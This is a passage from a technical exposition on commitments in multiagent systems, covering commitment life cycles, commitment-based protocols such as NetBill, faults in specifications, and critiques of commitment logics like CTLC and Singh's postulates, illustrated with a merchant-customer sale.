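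Singh's own definitions still refer to mental states. A promise creates a commitment that the promised thing will happen, another that the sender intends it, and a third, to the whole group, that the sender can keep such a promise. Anyone can check the first by waiting. The second is as hard to check as a belief, and Singh accepts that it is unusable in open systems. Some facts also need an authority to settle them, such as whether a payment has legally gone through. Commitments can therefore be verified only as far as the parties agree on how to establish the facts.

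Agents also need to agree on what each message means in their own trade. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a later retrospective, Singh doubts that a general-purpose language for all agents is a good idea. For example, a broker's quote for a share only reports the last known price, while a shop's quote is an offer to sell. That offer may stay open for 30 days between businesses, or for a minute on an airline's website.

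### The life cycle of a commitment

Write C(x, y, p, q) for the commitment of debtor x to creditor y that q will hold if p does. The merchant's promise, with m for the merchant and c for the customer, is:

C(m, c, *paid*, *delivered*)

*Paid* is the antecedent and *delivered* is the consequent. An unconditional commitment has an antecedent that is always true. A later section defines when a formula containing the operator C is true in a model. Here we only need to know which events change a commitment.

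| Step | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor makes the commitment | The merchant sends the offer |
| Detach | The antecedent becomes true | The customer pays, and the merchant now owes delivery outright |
| Discharge | The consequent becomes true | The merchant delivers |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The merchant withdraws the offer |
| Release | The creditor lets the debtor off | The customer no longer wants the goods |
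| Assign | The creditor names a new creditor | The customer passes the claim to a friend, whom the merchant now owes |
| Delegate | The debtor names a new debtor | The merchant passes the order to a wholesaler, which now owes delivery |
| Violate | After detachment, it becomes too late for the consequent | The last day for delivery passes |

Torroni, Chesani and colleagues (2009) define six of these as operations in *Modelling Interactions via Commitments and Expectations*. The other two, detachment and violation, follow from the facts. A commitment can be discharged without ever being detached, for example if the merchant delivers before the customer pays.

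The basic operations leave gaps that a protocol designer has to fill. A commitment would not bind a merchant that could freely cancel it after payment, so Singh treats a debtor as compliant only if it discharges every detached commitment, and cancelling one counts as a failure. Torroni and colleagues leave limits on cancelling to each field of application. Delegation as defined requires no consent from the customer or the wholesaler, although either might reasonably object.

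The customer should not be able to commit the merchant to anything just by making a request. Fornara and Colombetti (2003), in *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language*, therefore add an earlier stage called "unset". A request creates an unset commitment with the receiver as debtor. It binds the receiver only if the receiver accepts, and it lapses if the receiver refuses or lets a time limit pass.

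The creditor need not be the one who benefits. A carrier may owe a merchant the delivery of a parcel to a customer, and then only the merchant can release the carrier. A debtor also need not *intend* to do what it owes. In Singh's example, an airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It has a commitment to every passenger, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. If more than 100 turn up, those left behind have a claim, whatever the airline planned or expected.

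### A good run and a bad run

Let the merchant promise on day 1 to deliver by day 10 if the customer pays by day 5:

C(m, c, *paid by day 5*, *delivered by day 10*)

In the good run, the customer pays on day 3, which detaches the commitment. The merchant sees the notice of payment and delivers on day 6, which discharges the commitment.

In the bad run, the customer also pays on day 3, but the channel loses the notice. The payment still detaches the commitment, because the antecedent concerns the payment, not the notice. The merchant cannot tell whether the notice was lost or the customer has not paid, so it keeps waiting. When day 10 ends with no delivery, the merchant has violated the commitment without knowing it owed anything.

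This result follows from making commitments independent of what anyone believes, though it may seem harsh. Singh rejects the older idea of defining commitments by mutual beliefs, partly because messages that may be delayed indefinitely generally cannot create mutual belief, just as messages over a lossy channel cannot create common knowledge. If the merchant's commitment in this sale required common knowledge of the payment, the merchant would never owe anything.

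The customer now counts the commitment as detached, but the merchant does not. *Tosca* (2017) uses the term "commitment alignment" for the requirement that agents draw compatible conclusions about their commitments even though each sees only part of what happens. It presents a method for generating message protocols that support alignment.

A designer could also change the antecedent from *paid* to *notice received*. The merchant would then always know when it owed the goods, but a customer whose notice got lost would have paid without being owed anything. The choice of antecedent determines who bears the risk of the unreliable channel, and a checker will accept either version.

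### Protocols defined by what messages do

A conventional protocol lists the permitted sequences of messages. In a simplified version of NetBill, a 1990s protocol for selling digital goods, the customer asks for a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts, and the merchant sends the encrypted goods. The customer then sends a payment order, and the merchant replies with a receipt that contains the decryption key.

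Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, specify the same protocol by the effects of its messages.

| Message | Effect |
|---|---|
| Quote | The merchant commits to send the goods if the customer accepts, and to send the receipt if the customer pays |
| Acceptance | The customer commits to pay if the merchant sends the goods |
| Goods | The goods count as delivered, and the merchant commits to send the receipt if the customer pays |
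| Payment order | The customer counts as having paid, provided that the goods have been delivered |
| Receipt | The receipt counts as delivered, provided that the customer has paid |

This specification has no first message and no final stage. A run is complete when nobody has an outstanding unconditional commitment. Agents may take any route to such a point, which allows several runs that the original sequence forbids:

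- The merchant sends a quote that nobody asked for, as an advertisement.
- The customer accepts without asking the price, because the matter is urgent or the sum is small.
- The merchant sends the goods first, as with trial software.

In the last of these, sending the goods also commits the merchant to send the receipt if the customer pays. The customer decides to keep the software and sends a payment order, which detaches that commitment. The merchant then discharges the commitment by sending the receipt with the key, completing the run in three messages.

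An agent can also work out such routes itself. Yolum and Singh gave a planning program the message definitions and asked how to reach a point where the merchant has delivered and the customer owes payment. It returned two runs, one with a quote, an acceptance and the goods, and another without the quote. For agents that cannot plan like this, a designer can compile the specification into a finite-state machine in advance. Singh notes that such a machine often covers more of the important cases than one drawn by hand, and may be too large for anyone to draw.

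Fornara and Colombetti expected most practical agents to be simple programs that follow a script, so they kept a diagram of permitted steps. But every message in the diagram keeps its meaning from a general library, so a designer can test whether the diagram makes sense. They require, among other things, that every message allowed at a stage be possible there, that no commitment remain open at a final stage, and that any two routes to the same stage leave the same commitments open.

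The last condition is harder to apply where steps repeat. In their auction example, the highest bidder and the price change in every round. The designer therefore has to find a description that stays true throughout: the auctioneer owes the goods to whoever has made the highest bid, at that price, provided the auctioneer accepts no higher bid.

The choice between the two approaches depends partly on how much harm an unexpected run can do. A NetBill merchant risks little by sending the goods first, because they are useless without the key. But a merchant who ships a washing machine before the customer has agreed to pay has discharged its promise and has no claim on the customer.

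### Faults in commitment specifications

If the merchant promises to deliver "eventually", with no deadline, no observer can ever detect a violation, because the merchant can always still deliver tomorrow. Yolum and Singh define commitments with this weakness. They treat a commitment that is still open at the end of a run as a sign of violation, but somebody has to decide that the run has ended. Fornara and Colombetti instead attach a time interval to each condition and specify whether it must hold at some moment in the interval or throughout. If the merchant has not delivered by the end of day 10, "delivered at some moment up to day 10" becomes false and the commitment is violated at that point.

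The antecedent needs a deadline too. Otherwise the customer could pay years later and demand the goods at the old price. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, give both conditions a deadline in their purchase example. The two deadlines should not coincide, since a customer who paid at the last minute would leave the merchant no time to deliver. Fornara and Colombetti's auction avoids this by setting the payment deadline before the delivery deadline.

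**Circular conditions.** Suppose the merchant wants a claim on the customer and the two exchange these promises:

C(m, c, *paid*, *delivered*) and C(c, m, *delivered*, *paid*)

Suppose two parties each commit to perform if the other does. If both wait, neither commitment is ever detached, neither party is in violation, and the run is complete by Yolum and Singh's definition. Either party can end the deadlock by performing first, but neither is obliged to.

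Making one promise conditional on the other party's commitment, rather than on its performance, removes the deadlock. In NetBill, the customer accepts by committing to pay on delivery. The merchant then owes the goods and has to deliver first. In Fornara and Colombetti's auction, a bidder owes the money once the auctioneer is committed to handing over the goods in return for payment, so the bidder has to pay first. The two designs therefore differ in which party has to trust the other.

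Suppose a customer orders two identical lamps in separate purchases, and the specification has only one fact called *delivered*. Delivering one lamp then discharges the merchant's commitments for both, and one payment detaches both. Yolum and Singh prevent this by adding a transaction number to every fact, so the merchant must bring about both *delivered(51)* and *delivered(52)*. Numbering only the commitments would not help, because both would still refer to the same *delivered* fact.

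Yolum and Singh's rules detach a commitment only when an event makes its antecedent true. Suppose the merchant sends the goods first and the customer then accepts. The acceptance creates a commitment to pay if the goods arrive, but because they have already arrived, no later event triggers the debt. Read literally, the rules let the customer keep the goods without owing anything, and the run counts as complete. A designer can fix this by having the rules check whether a commitment's antecedent or consequent already holds when an agent creates it.

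In all four cases, the faulty specification can make a bad run look compliant, so a checker that only looks for violations would pass it. It is therefore worth testing a specification on a few runs that ought to fail, such as one where the merchant takes the money and does nothing. Shared commitments can also make a compliant run look bad, because a single payment makes the merchant count as owing delivery on both purchases.

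### Rules about order

Commitments describe what agents must achieve but not the order in which they must act. Critics object that many activities need rules about order as well. Singh concedes part of this point in the original proposal, noting that a bid made before the auctioneer has advertised the item has no definite content. Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio (2011), in *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations*, add cases where law or custom sets the order. A member of an assembly may not speak before being given the floor, and an insurer pays a surgeon only after the operation. A conditional commitment does not express the insurer's rule, because it allows the consequent to come true before the antecedent.

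Yolum and Singh handle some of these cases with preconditions. For example, a payment order counts as payment only after delivery. Marengo and colleagues object that this method puts the rule inside the definition of a message, where it is hard to find and change, and makes breaking the rule impossible instead of merely wrong. They prefer to state the rule separately, as a constraint on facts, such as "*paid* before *sent*". An agent can break such a constraint and face a penalty. If the merchant later accepts credit cards as well as cash, the constraint needs no change, because both make *paid* true.

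A free-standing constraint does not determine who is to blame for a breach. If a patient has surgery before the required referral, either the surgeon acted too early or the physician too late. Marengo and colleagues therefore also allow a commitment to contain an order, as in C(x, y, true, *a before b*), which makes x responsible to y for both events and their order. Torroni and colleagues describe an alternative based on expectations, which are rules about which events should or should not happen. Expectations can express order and deadlines, but they have no built-in debtor.

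Some rules about the order of actions are better treated as an agent's own policy than as a commitment. "Never deliver before payment" protects the merchant, so a regular customer has no reason to complain if the merchant trusts them and delivers first. The rule belongs in a commitment only if someone else, such as a lender, is entitled to have the merchant follow it.

Chopra and colleagues separate order from obligation, with one specification for which messages an agent may send, given what it has already sent and received, and another for what those messages mean in terms of commitments. The first does not require messages to arrive in order, or at all. An agent can therefore tell from its own history whether it may send a message, but in the bad run the merchant would not have learned from this that it owed the goods.

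An agent that takes on a commitment about order must also be able to keep it. Marengo and colleagues call a commitment safe if the debtor has enough control to discharge it, through its own actions or through commitments that others have made to it. If the merchant promised a lender "*paid* before *delivered*" in their sense, it would be committed to the customer paying as well as to the order of the two events. The merchant can withhold delivery on its own, but for the payment it needs a commitment from the customer, who may break it.

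## Giving a commitment a truth condition

The previous section gave rules for creating, detaching and discharging a commitment such as C(m, c, *paid*, *delivered*). A model checker also has to determine in which states of a model the merchant is committed. A designer can store the commitment as a record whose status changes with events, or treat C as an operator like K_i, whose truth at a state follows from the rest of the model.

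### Records and operators

A record is a piece of data in the state. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that delegates work creates a record with three parts: the requested outcome and its terms, the current stage of the life cycle, and what each party is responsible for at that stage. For the sale, a single variable with the values *none*, *conditional*, *detached*, *discharged* and *violated* would be enough.

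An ordinary model checker can handle such a variable. A record also preserves history, so it can distinguish between two states where the customer has paid and the merchant has not delivered, but the merchant made a promise in only one of them. Cancelling or reassigning a commitment only requires changing an entry.

The objection is that the variable has no meaning of its own. If the modeller forgets the rule that ties *discharged* to delivery, the checker can prove that the merchant discharges every commitment even in a system where no goods are ever delivered. Bentahar, El-Menshawy and colleagues (2012), in *Communicative Commitments*, criticize such variables for treating commitments as mere tokens, which Singh's criterion of meaningfulness rules out. They add that designers usually translate commitments into variables by hand, with no proof that the translation is faithful. A modeller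 can partly address this by checking the rules, for example with AG(*discharged* → *delivered*), but has to think of each check.

Bentahar and colleagues also object to treating commitment as a predicate in ordinary predicate logic, because that logic lets us replace a name with any other name for the same thing. Committing to deliver item *a* is not the same as committing to deliver item *b*, even if *a* and *b* turn out to be the same item. An operator solves only part of this problem because it still cannot separate two contents that are true at exactly the same states of the model, though a record that stores their wording can.

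### The 2011 definition

El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues (2011), in *On the Verification of Social Commitments and Time*, added a commitment operator to CTL and called the result CTLC. Their C(i, j, φ) is unconditional: debtor i is committed to creditor j that φ. The models are interpreted systems, and the definition has two parts:

- State w′ is accessible from w if there is a state w″, different from w, such that i has the same local state at w, w″ and w′, and j has the same local state at w″ and w′.
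- C(i, j, φ) is true at w if at least one state is accessible from w and φ is true at every accessible state.

The intermediate state w″, which El Menshawy and colleagues describe as reflecting the debtor's uncertainty about where it is, adds very little to the definition of accessibility, as their proof that checking CTLC reduces to checking CTLK shows. If w′ differs from w, then w′ can itself serve as w″. The condition on the creditor j becomes trivial, since j has the same local state at w′ as at w′, and the only remaining condition is that the debtor i has the same local state at w and w′. Between distinct states, then, accessibility is the debtor's inability to tell them apart. The creditor matters only when we ask whether w is accessible from itself, which requires another state that neither party can tell from w.

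It follows that if debtor i cannot distinguish w from some other state, K_i φ implies C(i, j, φ) for every creditor j, so i is "committed" to everything it knows. Conversely, if C(i, j, φ) and φ are both true at w, then i knows φ. C differs from knowledge mainly in that φ may be false at the actual state. A debtor with no uncertainty is committed to nothing.

In the sale, suppose the merchant's local state records the notice and whether the merchant has sent the goods, as a merchant's books normally would.

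| State | States accessible for merchant as debtor, customer as creditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | Lost | The merchant is committed to *paid*, which is false |
| Lost | Unpaid | The merchant is committed to ¬*paid*, which is false, and to ¬*delivered* |
| Arrived | none | The merchant is committed to nothing |
| Delivered | none | The merchant is committed to nothing |

At Lost the merchant owes the goods, but under the formula it is committed to *not* delivering them. At Arrived it has the notice and should deliver next, yet the formula gives it no commitments.

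The table is also a counterexample to El Menshawy and colleagues' claim that the logic's accessibility relation is transitive. Lost is accessible from Unpaid and Unpaid is accessible from Lost, so transitivity would make Unpaid accessible from itself. It isn't, because the customer can tell Unpaid from Lost.

The 2011 logic also has operators for fulfilment and violation. A commitment that holds at state s is fulfilled at a later state t if t is accessible from s, and violated at t if no state in t's past or future is accessible from s. Under these definitions, the merchant's supposed commitment at Unpaid that the customer has paid is fulfilled if the customer pays and the notice gets lost, but violated if the customer pays and the notice arrives. Even a checker that implements the definitions perfectly will therefore give answers unrelated to promises.

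### Channels between the agents

The 2012 paper by Bentahar and colleagues revises the definition so that commitments depend on communication. Each agent now has Boolean variables, and two agents have a channel if they share one. For debtor i and creditor j, state s′ is accessible from s when four conditions hold:

- i has the same local state at s and s′.
- The shared variable has the same value for j at s′ as it had for i at s.
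- Every variable of j's that i does not share has the same value for j at s and s′.
- The system can get from s to s′.

Intuitively, i puts a value into the channel at s and j has received it by s′. C(i, j, φ) is true at s if φ is true at every accessible state. Because the values in the channel are unconnected to φ, the truth of the commitment does not depend on the content of any message. The objection that records do not account for meaning therefore also applies to this operator.

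Three axioms hold:

- K: C(i, j, φ → ψ) → (C(i, j, φ) → C(i, j, ψ)). Commitments are closed under implication.
- D: C(i, j, φ) → ¬C(i, j, ¬φ). Nobody is committed both to something and to its opposite.
- 4: C(i, j, φ) → C(i, j, C(i, j, φ)). Whoever is committed is also committed to being committed. Bentahar and colleagues defend this by saying that an agent that conveys φ also conveys that it is conveying φ.

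Axiom 4 follows from the definition, since this relation is transitive. Axiom D needs every state to have an accessible state, which Bentahar and colleagues assume. The sale breaks this assumption because its channel can lose messages, so the example falls outside the logic. At Lost, the customer's side of the channel has the value "sent" and the merchant's side has the value "nothing". The system stays at Lost forever, so the two values never agree. Lost therefore has no accessible state, and every commitment is true there, including a commitment to a contradiction.

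Even if the channel is good enough to satisfy the assumption, closure under implication has odd results. If every delivery in the model empties the shelf, a merchant who is committed to a customer to deliver is also committed to that customer that the shelf will be empty. Each agent is also committed at all times, to every other agent, to every tautology. These are the same idealisations as logical omniscience, which is a convenient fiction about what agents know, but they are harder to excuse here because a debtor could face a complaint over the extra commitments.

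The revision also preserves the link with knowledge. The debtor's local state is the same in every accessible state, so anything the debtor knows is true in all of them, and K_i φ implies C(i, j, φ) without any condition about uncertainty. A merchant that knows the customer has paid is therefore committed to the customer having paid. This overlap matters for any logic that contains both operators, such as CTLKC+ in the next section.

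*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026), a more recent operator account, models a group's joint commitments on distributed knowledge, which is what the members would know if they pooled their local states. A group can be jointly committed to something that no member is committed to alone. An agent can also be absent from a state, in which case it has no joint commitments there. This distinguishes someone who says "I will not come to your party" from someone who never picks up the phone.

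### Can a merchant that records its deliveries fulfil a commitment?

In the 2012 logic, a commitment is fulfilled at a state s if s is accessible from some state where the commitment holds. Bentahar and colleagues illustrate this with a merchant that commits to delivering an item and then reaches one of two accessible states where it has delivered.

This only works if the merchant's local state is the same before and after delivery. Bentahar and colleagues justify the condition by saying that a sender learns nothing new from its own message. That is reasonable for a message that conveys information, but a merchant that promises to act will normally note that it has acted. The definition then makes the merchant committed to delivering exactly when it has already delivered. Before delivery, every accessible state contains the note "not delivered", so *delivered* is false at all of them and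 C(m, c, *delivered*) is false. After delivery, *delivered* is true at all of them and the formula is true.

Such a merchant can satisfy the formula for fulfilment, but only by moving from one state after delivery to another (or staying where it is). It never goes from owing the goods to having sent them. The same problem hides violations. Bentahar and colleagues express violation as

EF(C(i, j, φ) ∧ EG ¬Fu(C(i, j, φ))),

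where Fu means "is fulfilled". In words, some run reaches a state where the commitment holds and can continue from there without ever fulfilling it. A merchant that takes the money and does nothing has no commitment to deliver at any point, so this formula cannot catch it.

If a modeller records the delivery in another agent's local state, such as the carrier's, instead of the merchant's, the merchant can send the goods again. This is because an agent's protocol determines its actions from its own local state. Changing the content to AF *delivered*, "the merchant will deliver eventually", avoids the clash between the content and the merchant's local state. However, the commitment can then count as fulfilled before the goods are sent, since fulfilment requires only that AF *delivered* be true.

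Debtors that cannot perform pose a further difficulty. Every commitment has an accessible state that the system can reach and where the content is true, so C(i, j, φ) implies EF φ. As Bentahar and colleagues note, a formula expressing that fulfilment has become impossible can therefore never be true. If a warehouse fire makes delivery impossible, the merchant's commitment ceases to hold at that moment, even though the customer would most like to rely on it then.

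### Singh's alternative: a list of what is owed

*Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008), which predates CTLC, proposes a semantics that does not use an accessibility relation. It covers practical commitments, which are about what the debtor will bring about, such as delivery, and dialectical commitments, which are about what the debtor claims to be the case, perhaps only for the sake of argument. Of the two quotes in the previous section, the broker's is dialectical and the shop's is practical.

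Singh's commitments are conditional from the start. C(r, u) is the previous section's notation with the names of debtor and creditor left out.

An accessibility relation gives each state one set of worlds, and the operator asks whether the content is true at all of them. Singh instead adapts an idea from the logician Krister Segerberg and gives each moment a set *of sets* of moments. Since a proposition is the set of moments at which it is true, this amounts to a list of propositions. Write r for the set of moments at which r is true. For each moment t, debtor x, creditor y and antecedent, a function D supplies a list, and a dialectical commitment C(r, u) is true at t if and only if

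u ∈ D_{x,y}(t, r).

Practical commitments work the same way, except that the sets on the list contain periods instead of moments. The content u becomes the set of all periods that end with u true, which represents all the ways to bring u about. In the sale, the merchant's list for the antecedent *paid* contains the set of periods that end in delivery. The list need not contain any tautology or anything the merchant knows, and it does not depend on the merchant's local state. This fits Singh's view that a commitment holds regardless of what the parties believe.

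On its own, the list can contain anything, so Singh adds postulates that a designer can choose from. Each corresponds to a constraint on the function.

| Postulate | Content | Singh's view |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge | u → ¬C(r, u) | keeps |
| Partial detachment | C(r ∧ s, u) ∧ r → C(s, u) | keeps |
| Monotonicity | If s entails r, then C(r, u) gives C(s, u) | keeps |
| Joining antecedents | C(r, u) ∧ C(s, u) → C(r ∨ s, u) | keeps |
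| Joining consequents | C(r, u) ∧ C(r, v) → C(r, u ∧ v) | keeps |
| Consistency | ¬C(r, false) | keeps |
| Strong consistency | C(r, u) → ¬C(r, ¬u) | keeps |
| Nonvacuity | If r entails u, then ¬C(r, u) | keeps |
| Chaining | If u entails s, then C(r, u) and C(s, v) give C(r, v) | doubts in general |
| Weakening | C(r, u ∧ v) ∧ ¬u → C(r, u) | keeps |
| Elimination on detachment | r → ¬C(r, u) | rejects |

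Under partial detachment, if a pharmacy has promised medicine to anyone who shows a prescription and pays, then once a customer shows the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to providing the medicine on payment alone. Nonvacuity excludes empty promises such as "if the light is on, the light will be on", including all commitments to tautologies. Singh rejects elimination on detachment, under which a commitment ends once its antecedent holds, because a commitment whose antecedent is always true would end immediately, so no unconditional commitment could exist.

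The postulates Singh keeps are still too strong together. Suppose the merchant is committed to delivering if the customer pays. By monotonicity, it is also committed to delivering if the customer pays *and the merchant delivers*, because that condition entails payment. But the condition also entails delivery, so by nonvacuity there is no such commitment. The same argument works for any antecedent and consequent, so a model that satisfies both postulates contains no commitments. Singh's completeness theorem still holds for every subset of the postulates, but for this subset it describes only models without commitments. Monotonicity needs an exception for conditions that entail the consequent. So does weakening, which conflicts with nonvacuity in a similar way.

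Partial detachment also causes trouble when it relies on a condition that is true now but may stop being true. Suppose a merchant is committed to delivering if the customer has paid. *Paid* is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "paid or complained" and "paid or not complained". While the customer has not complained, the second conjunct is true, so partial detachment leaves the merchant committed to delivering if the customer has paid or complained. By monotonicity, the merchant must then deliver if the customer complains without paying. Singh discusses restricting commitments to stable propositions, which stay true once they become true, but presents this as a convenience for distributed systems and does not require it. Partial detachment needs at least that restriction on the part of the antecedent that has already been met.

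Neither Singh's logic nor the 2012 CTLC can represent the overbooked airline from the previous section if a single travel agency buys all 120 tickets. The rule for joining consequents in Singh's logic and axiom K in CTLC each combine the tickets into one commitment that 120 people board a plane with 100 seats. Consistency in Singh's logic and axiom D in CTLC rule out that commitment, so neither logic allows the airline to have sold the agency all the tickets, even though airlines do oversell flights.

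### Does a fulfilled commitment still hold?

Under Singh's discharge postulate, a commitment ends as soon as its content is true. If a merchant sends an offer together with the goods, the offer therefore cannot create a commitment to deliver them, because they have already been delivered. Singh suggests that designers define the offer's effect as *delivered* ∨ C(*paid*, *delivered*), which also holds when the merchant has already delivered the goods.

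Bentahar and colleagues took the opposite position in 2012. In their logic, Fu(C(i, j, φ)) → C(i, j, φ) is valid, so a commitment still holds when the debtor has fulfilled it. They gave two reasons for rejecting the rule that fulfilment ends a commitment. Under that rule, an agent could not fulfil a commitment at the moment of making it, as an agent does when it reports something already true. The rule would also need a further axiom to prevent an agent from fulfilling a commitment that had never existed.

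A year later, the same group reversed its position in *Representing and Reasoning about Communicative Conditional Commitments* (El Kholy, El Menshawy and colleagues, 2013), which calls the 2012 result a "fulfillment paradox" and requires that a fulfilled commitment no longer hold. *Formal Specification and Automatic Verification of Conditional Commitments* (El Kholy, El Menshawy and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a customer who commits to paying a merchant $500. If the commitment is still active after the transfer, the customer apparently has to pay again.

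The two sides are partly talking about different things. A statement still binds its speaker after it turns out to be true, so the 2012 position makes some sense for dialectical commitments (though Singh applies discharge to both these and commitments to act). It makes no sense for commitments to act, and the formulas in the case studies are about such commitments, for example to pay or to repair a car.

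El Kholy and colleagues changed both the relation and the definition to make commitments end on fulfilment. An accessible state must now be exactly one step away, and the relation is no longer transitive in general. But the debtor's local state still has to stay the same, which causes a worse problem for a merchant that records its deliveries. Fulfilment now requires *delivered* to be true and C(m, c, *delivered*) to be false at the same state. Once the merchant has delivered, its record is the same in every accessible state, so *delivered* is true in all of them. The commitment is therefore true there too, and the merchant can never fulfil it.

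The 2013 logic also has weak and strong conditional commitments. Both require the consequent to be true at every accessible state where the antecedent is true, and the strong form also requires at least one such state to exist. In the earlier example, the merchant promises to deliver once it has received a notice. Before the notice comes, the merchant has not received one in any accessible state, because receiving it would change the merchant's local state. So the merchant is weakly committed both to delivering on notice and to *not* delivering on notice, but has no strong commitment on that condition.

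### Computing the list

Bentahar and colleagues object that Singh's semantics cannot be run as it stands, because he does not say how to compute D in practice. A model checker would first need an equivalent definition in terms of Kripke models or interpreted systems. Singh had already acknowledged this gap and suggested either developing new model-checking methods for the logic or finding an equivalent Kripke semantics for particular sets of postulates. In 2015, El Kholy and colleagues still described both as open problems.

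CTLC does not have this problem, since its relation comes directly from the local states and variables of an interpreted system. This is an advantage, and later work has kept the commitment operator. *Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems*, for instance, adds a trust operator to CTLC. But the relation is easy to compute because CTLC derives what an agent owes from what its local state contains, and this also causes the wrong answers in the sale.

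In a finite model, testing whether a set is on a given list is trivial, but Singh's definition does not specify how the list is filled. A complete table would also be enormous, since a model with n states has 2^n propositions that could serve as antecedents. A designer would have to store the promises actually made and calculate the rest from the postulates when needed.

The messages contain those promises. When the merchant sends its offer, a program can enter *delivered* under the antecedent *paid* in a commitment record, then remove the entry when the merchant delivers or the customer releases the merchant. This record supplies what Singh's function lacks and gets its meaning from the truth condition. The postulates would need the repairs above before anyone relied on them, and the designer would still have to write correct rules for updating the record.

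## Stating requirements that join knowledge and obligation

A commitment record holds what the merchant owes, and the knowledge operators describe what each party knows. Some requirements on the sale need both in one formula, such as that the merchant must always know when it owes the goods. Whether the sale can meet that requirement depends on how the merchant words its promise.

### Payment or known payment

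The merchant can make delivery conditional on the payment, or on its own knowledge of the payment:

- Payment promise: C(m, c, *paid*, *delivered*)
- Knowledge promise: C(m, c, K_m *paid*, *delivered*)

Suppose both parties know of the promise. Just after the customer sends the notice, both also know that the merchant has not delivered yet. Here *owed* means "the merchant has a detached commitment to deliver". Under the payment promise, *owed* is true at that moment wherever *paid* is true, and under the knowledge promise, it is true wherever K_m *paid* is true.

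| World | Promise | *owed* | K_m *owed* | K_c *owed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | payment | no | no | no |
| Lost | payment | yes | no | yes |
| Arrived | payment | yes | yes | yes |
| Unpaid | knowledge | no | no | no |
| Lost | knowledge | no | no | no |
| Arrived | knowledge | yes | yes | no |

The problem with the payment promise is that at Lost the merchant owes the goods without knowing it. But if day 10 passes and no goods come, a customer who has paid knows that the merchant is in violation. Under the knowledge promise, the merchant would be in violation at Arrived but not at Lost, and the customer cannot tell these worlds apart, so the customer does not know whether the merchant owes anything. A receipt that got through would resolve this, because the customer would then know K_m *paid*. However, the merchant decides whether to send one, and a dishonest merchant does better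 by not sending it.

In this model, the knowledge promise is equivalent to the earlier section's promise conditional on *notice received*, because the notice is the merchant's only source of information. The two promises would not be equivalent if the merchant could also look at its bank statement.

We can write the two desirable properties as formulas:

- The debtor always knows: AG(*owed* → K_m *owed*)
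- The creditor always knows: AG(*owed* → K_c *owed*)

No antecedent can limit the obligation to cases where the customer has paid and also ensure that both parties know of it whenever it holds. Suppose one did, and the merchant owes the goods at Arrived. The customer must know this but considers Lost possible, so the merchant also owes them at Lost. The merchant must know it there but considers Unpaid possible, so it also owes them at Unpaid, where nobody has paid. Adding receipts only lengthens the chain of worlds. This is the same argument that shows common knowledge is impossible, since a condition that both parties know of whenever it holds is common knowledge whenever it holds.

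A designer therefore has to weaken something. One option is to keep the payment promise and require only AG(*owed* → AF K_m *owed*), so that the merchant finds out eventually. This requirement holds if the customer keeps resending the notice and the channel delivers at least one copy. Another option is to keep the payment promise but make the penalty depend on knowledge, so that the merchant owes a refund for any missed delivery, plus a fine if K_m *paid* was true. The customer then always knows that it has a claim, but not always how large it is.

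### Duties that wait for knowledge

The knowledge promise rests on the moral intuition that nobody can be at fault for ignoring a problem they had no way of knowing about. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan (2006) turn this intuition into a definition in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*. In their main example, a doctor named Uma has no duty to treat her sick neighbour Sam until his daughter Ann tells her about the illness.

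The model consists of histories, which are sequences of events. Each agent sees some of the events and only a clock tick in place of the others. Every complete history has a numerical value, the same for all agents. An action *a* is good at a given moment, written G(*a*), if every best continuation of the history so far includes performing *a*. Agent i is obliged to perform *a* if and only if i is the only agent who can perform *a* and i knows that *a* is good, written K_i G(*a*).

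In the doctor example, a history in which Sam stays well and Uma leaves him alone has value 2. A history in which Uma treats his illness, or embarrasses herself by offering to treat him when he is healthy, has value 1. If Sam falls ill and Uma never treats him, the value is 0. Before Ann speaks, Uma cannot rule out that Sam is well, and if he is, it is best to do nothing, so K_u G(*treat*) is false. Ann is truthful, so after her message Sam is ill in every history Uma considers possible. In those histories, treating him has value 1 and not treating him has value 0, so K_u G(*treat*) is true.

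These values don't depend on when Uma treats Sam, which is a problem for any duty with a deadline. A history in which she treats him next year also gets 1, so waiting is as good as acting now. Pacuit and colleagues allow "performing an action" to mean performing it eventually. The example works on that reading, but Uma's duty can then never become overdue. If the values fell with every delay, she would have a duty to act at once.

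The definition also explains why people have a duty to pass on information. Ann should tell Uma about the illness, provided Ann knows that Uma will treat Sam if she learns of it. To derive this, Pacuit and colleagues assume what they call common knowledge of ethicality, which means it is common knowledge that each agent's own preferences match the shared values. By the same reasoning, the customer would have a duty to resend a lost notice. But the assumption fails in the sale, because the merchant would rather have the money and keep the goods. People make commitments largely because they do not share goals. The logic also does not represent a creditor, so it cannot express that the customer, rather than somebody else, may complain or release the merchant.

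An agent never loses an obligation of this kind by learning more, because new information only removes histories, and what was true in all of them is true in those that remain. But people do lose duties when they learn more. Uma is about to give a hospital patient the usual drug when a nurse, Rebecca, tells her that the patient is allergic to it. Pacuit and colleagues handle this with a *default obligation*, B_i G(*a*), which depends only on the most plausible histories. Rebecca's news rules out the histories without an allergy, and Uma's duty shifts to another drug. Similarly, a merchant whose customers could forge notices has only a default obligation to deliver when a notice arrives, and loses it if the bank reports no payment.

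This definition can leave every member of a group without an obligation. In the traditional account of the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, at least 38 neighbours saw or heard part of the attack, and about 35 minutes passed before anyone called the police. Each witness knew that the best histories were those in which somebody called, but in some of those the caller was another neighbour. So, according to Pacuit and colleagues, no witness had even a default obligation to call. For the same reason, if two warehouses can each fill an order, neither is obliged to fill it. A commitment avoids this problem by naming a specific agent as the debtor.

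### The duty to find out

If ignorance is always an excuse, a merchant can avoid every obligation to deliver by never opening its mail. Pacuit and colleagues recognize this problem and give the example of a hospital, which cannot plead ignorance of a patient's heart attack because it has a duty to be aware of its patients' condition. They treat the problem as a matter of designing good procedures and leave it outside their formal analysis.

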